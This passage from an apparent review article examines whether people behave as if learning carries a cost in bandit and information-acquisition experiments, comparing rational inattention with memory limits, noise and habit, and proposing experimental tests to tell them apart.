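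Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, gave people six pictures and seven keys, which were more actions than they could easily handle. Each picture had one right key, which earned 1, and five wrong ones, which lost 0.18. The seventh key, a "safety" key, always earned 0.2, so another key was worth pressing only if it had at least a 32% chance of being right. The analysis included the 75 of 101 participants who responded in time often enough. When they had two seconds to respond instead of half a second, they used more complex policies, pressed more of the keys, relied less on the safety key and earned more.

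These experiments change the situation from trial to trial, so they test a penalty on policy complexity, not on learning about arms. In a simple bandit, always pulling one arm has a policy complexity of zero, no matter how much the person learned before choosing it. Liu and Gershman even told participants the right key for every picture before the test, which left almost nothing to learn.

As Liu and Gershman point out, the bias towards common keys requires a default that people build up from their own behaviour. If the default were fixed and even, people would have no reason to favour those keys.

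### Does outside information replace attention?

Rational inattention predicts that people will put less effort into learning something themselves when they can get information about it without effort. Dasaratha and He (2026) tested this in *Attention and Social Learning* with grids of orange and purple balls, 115 of one colour and 110 of the other. In the first wave, 600 people guessed the majority colour. Those who earned $1.25 per correct guess were right 69% of the time, and those who earned 5 cents were right 63%. In the second wave, 393 people looked at a grid and made a first guess, knowing that they would then see the guess of someone from the first wave. They then made a final guess, which earned 50 cents if correct.

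Under any posterior-separable cost that satisfies mild conditions, including the entropy charge, a person should either study the grid and ignore the peer, or skip the grid and copy the peer. The earlier agent with a charge of 1 per nat is right 73.1% of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.620 after the charge, so it should ignore any peer who is right less than 62% of the time and copy any peer who does better. People should therefore study the grid at least as much with a less reliable peer as with a more reliable one.

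People who expected a guess from a poorly paid peer looked for 26 seconds on average, and those who expected one from a well-paid peer looked for 32. People also didn't keep what they had seen themselves separate from the peer's guess. Among those who had looked for at least ten seconds and then saw a contradictory guess, about 20% switched.

The first result may arise only because people with well-paid peers were used to working harder, since they had themselves earned $1.25 per correct guess in two practice rounds. The switching is stronger evidence, but it does not rule out every cost of attention. If counting becomes more tiresome as it goes on, a person may sensibly count once and follow the peer when the count is unclear.

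The rational-inattention agent in the earlier bandit example halved its research when it knew it would see its payoffs immediately. Dasaratha and He's results give little reason to expect people to do the same, although the participants in their experiment did not choose between bandit arms.

### Bandits under time pressure and mental load

Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, had 99 people play 40 rounds, each a four-armed bandit with 20 pulls. In half of the rounds people had 400 milliseconds for each choice and earned nothing for a late one, and in the other half they had no time limit. The fitted model adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's estimated mean, and a second bonus to the arm the person has just chosen.

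| | Unlimited time | 400 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to an arm's value | 9.21 | 7.31 |
| Bonus per point of uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Tendency to repeat the last choice | 1.58 | 1.91 |

An arm whose payoff was uncertain by 10 points received a bonus of 2.6 points without time pressure and 1.6 points with it. Under time pressure, people explored less often and in a less directed way. Their choices also followed value less closely. This counts as random exploration in the model, but it happened partly because people repeated choices that had given low payoffs. Even without a deadline, people took longer when they chose an uncertain arm, which suggests that directed exploration takes time.

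Wu and colleagues cite other experiments that conflict with this, in which people and monkeys became more drawn to uncertain options under time pressure. In their own experiment, the deadline applied only to choosing. The result of each pull stayed on the screen for 400 milliseconds in both conditions, so the deadline made it harder to use uncertainty in a decision but no harder to read the outcome.

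Mental load produces a similar loss of directed exploration. Cogliati Dezza, Cleeremans and Alexander (2019), in *Should we control?*, had 25 students play 128 games with three decks of cards while remembering nine digits, which were in random order on one day and numerical order on the other. In each game the students first made six forced choices, which left one deck untried in half the games, and then chose freely. Remembering the digits in random order, the harder task, reduced directed exploration but not random exploration. In the fitted model, the harder task interfered with combining reward and information into a single value.

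*The neurocognitive role of working memory load* reports that in a different learning task, where people had to respond or hold back, load made choices more random, whatever the difference in value between the options. The effect of load on randomness therefore differed between the two experiments, but neither suggests that load makes people seek out information.

The closest thing to evidence that people act as if learning carries a penalty comes from an experiment in which they chose between a better-known and a lesser-known option in order to learn about both. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* finds that people usually preferred the lesser-known option but avoided it when their overall uncertainty was highest, which is about when an entropy penalty would be largest. Avoidance was associated with faster decisions and did not impair learning,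 so it may have saved effort.

### When information costs money

A fee that the experimenter sets is easier to measure than mental effort. Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009), in *Be My Guinea Pig*, tested a two-period bandit in which each of two players could learn from the other's result as well as their own. The players valued information less than the theory predicted, but they still responded to which of them had more reason to explore. When only one player pulled the arm in the first period, at least 96% of the time it was the player the theory predicted.

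People place some value on what a pull reveals. Chernulich, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) had people choose between a constant payoff and a risky one that changed over time. More people chose the risky option when only those who chose it could see its payoffs than when everyone could see them.

When people can buy information without pulling an arm, they can also buy too much. Dasaratha and He describe a 2004 experiment by Kübler and Weizsäcker in which each person could pay for a private signal or copy the people before them. In theory only the first person should buy a signal, but many later people did too, even when it wasn't worth the price.

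In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues had people guess whether a jar held 60 red balls and 40 blue ones or the reverse. They could see four random balls free and buy five more. For a Bayesian, five balls alone raise the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 68.3%. After four free balls, five more raise it only from 64.8% to 73.3%, so the purchase is worth less than half as much. The researchers conclude that whether free information reduces purchases depends on timing.

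Together, these experiments do not support a single hidden penalty per bit of information. Such a penalty would explain why people undervalue information in a bandit, but it would also make them buy less information in other settings.

### Rival explanations

Limited memory explains some results better than a penalty on policy complexity. In *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, Gershman and Lai (2021) analysed 49 patients and 36 healthy people who had learned which key to press for each of two to six pictures. Patients used simpler policies and fell further below the maximum reward possible at their level of complexity than the healthy group did. If patients had only been saving effort, they could still have reached that maximum. Both groups earned less when there were more pictures, although policy complexity did not rise or fall steadily with the number of pictures.

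Policy complexity doesn't measure how many pictures a person has to remember. If the right answers are spread evenly over three keys and a person is right 90% of the time, with mistakes split evenly between the other two keys, their policy complexity is 1.02 bits whether there are three pictures or six. The worse performance with six therefore needs an explanation other than Gershman and Lai's suggestion that people spread a fixed capacity over more pictures. For example, people may forget which key is right.

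Poor memory may also explain why 13 people in Liu and Gershman's experiment earned 0.15 or less per trial. Always pressing the safety key would have earned 0.2 and required no policy complexity. In simulations, Liu and Gershman produced similar failures by adding noise to the agent's estimates of the payoffs.

Raising payoffs should help distinguish noise from a price on learning, because if the mental price stays the same, people should explore uncertain arms more. *The Effect of Reward Magnitude on Different Types of Exploration* reports that higher rewards in a two-armed bandit made people forget less and choose less randomly, but left uncertainty-directed exploration largely unchanged. This favours noise as the explanation, though not decisively. In the earlier coin example with δ = 0.9, multiplying the payoffs by 3.5 has the same effect as cutting a price of 0.35 per bit to 0.1. The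 threshold for exploring falls only from 0.208 to 0.172, a change that an experiment could easily miss.

Someone following a simple rule can make the same choices as an optimal agent with an information penalty. In the coin example, a person who always leaves the uncertain coin after one net loss chooses exactly as an optimal agent would if it started at even odds with a penalty of 0.35 per bit. Their choices would differ only if the problem became longer or the payoffs changed, which would move the optimal agent's threshold but not change the rule.

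Misperceived odds are another possible explanation, since pessimism about an arm can lead to the same choices as a penalty on learning. *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit* reduces this problem by telling subjects that each box's chance of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Experimenters can also ask people what they believe. Dasaratha and He's subjects put the accuracy of poorly paid peers at 57% and that of well-paid peers at 60%, when the true figures were 63% and 69%. Only 55% of subjects thought the better-paid peers were more accurate. But even these subjects did not look longer when they expected a less accurate peer, so mistaken beliefs were not the whole explanation.

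If a person has a stable penalty on information, it should carry over from one task to another. In Lai and Gershman's experiment, people's policy complexity in one task correlated at 0.43 to 0.57 with their complexity in another. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* tested 236 people on three bandits and three memory tasks, and 175 of them returned six weeks later. Its measures of exploration generalised across the bandits. However, a stable tendency to explore could come from an information penalty, a habit or a good memory.

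### Separating a price on learning from a price on habit

Most of the bandit experiments cannot distinguish a penalty on learning from a penalty on departing from habit, because both predict the same choice. When the students in Cogliati Dezza and colleagues' experiment avoided the untried deck, they were avoiding both the deck they knew least about and the one whose key they had not pressed.

An experimenter could distinguish a penalty on learning from a penalty on departing from a default by showing people the results of some pulls instead of making them press the keys. Suppose a person presses the key for arm A three times as often as the key for arm B, but sees equally many results from each. A penalty on learning gives them no reason to prefer A. If the penalty is instead on departing from a default that matches their past presses, and λ is 0.1 per nat, they choose both arms equally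 often only when B pays 0.11 more.

The opposite test keeps habit fixed and varies the information. Suppose that on the last pull of a game, a person chooses between the stronger and weaker arms of the previous section, both at even odds and neither pulled before. Both win half the time, so neither is riskier, but pulling the stronger arm yields 0.278 bits and pulling the weaker one yields 0.029. A person with an unavoidable price of 0.1 per bit should prefer the weaker arm by 0.025, but a person with only a price on habit should be indifferent.

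A third approach is to charge people for seeing a result. In *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025), 154 subjects learned the cost of exploring before each round and chose whether to explore or skip. Their choices reveal the highest cost each person will accept. In a bandit, however, a low limit could come from a penalty on information or from a penalty on departing from a default, because both lower the value of seeing a result. In the earlier two-pull example at even odds, a penalty of 0.1 per bit lowers the value of seeing the first result from 0.09 to 0.062, while a penalty of 0.1 per nat on departing from an even default lowers it to 0.036.

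The last result is more revealing because it can't improve any later choice. If the person keeps the payoff either way, a penalty of 0.1 per bit should make them willing to give up as much as 0.028 to leave the result unread. A penalty on habit gives them no reason to give up anything. But people often want to know things they cannot use, and that curiosity could hide the effect of a small penalty on learning.
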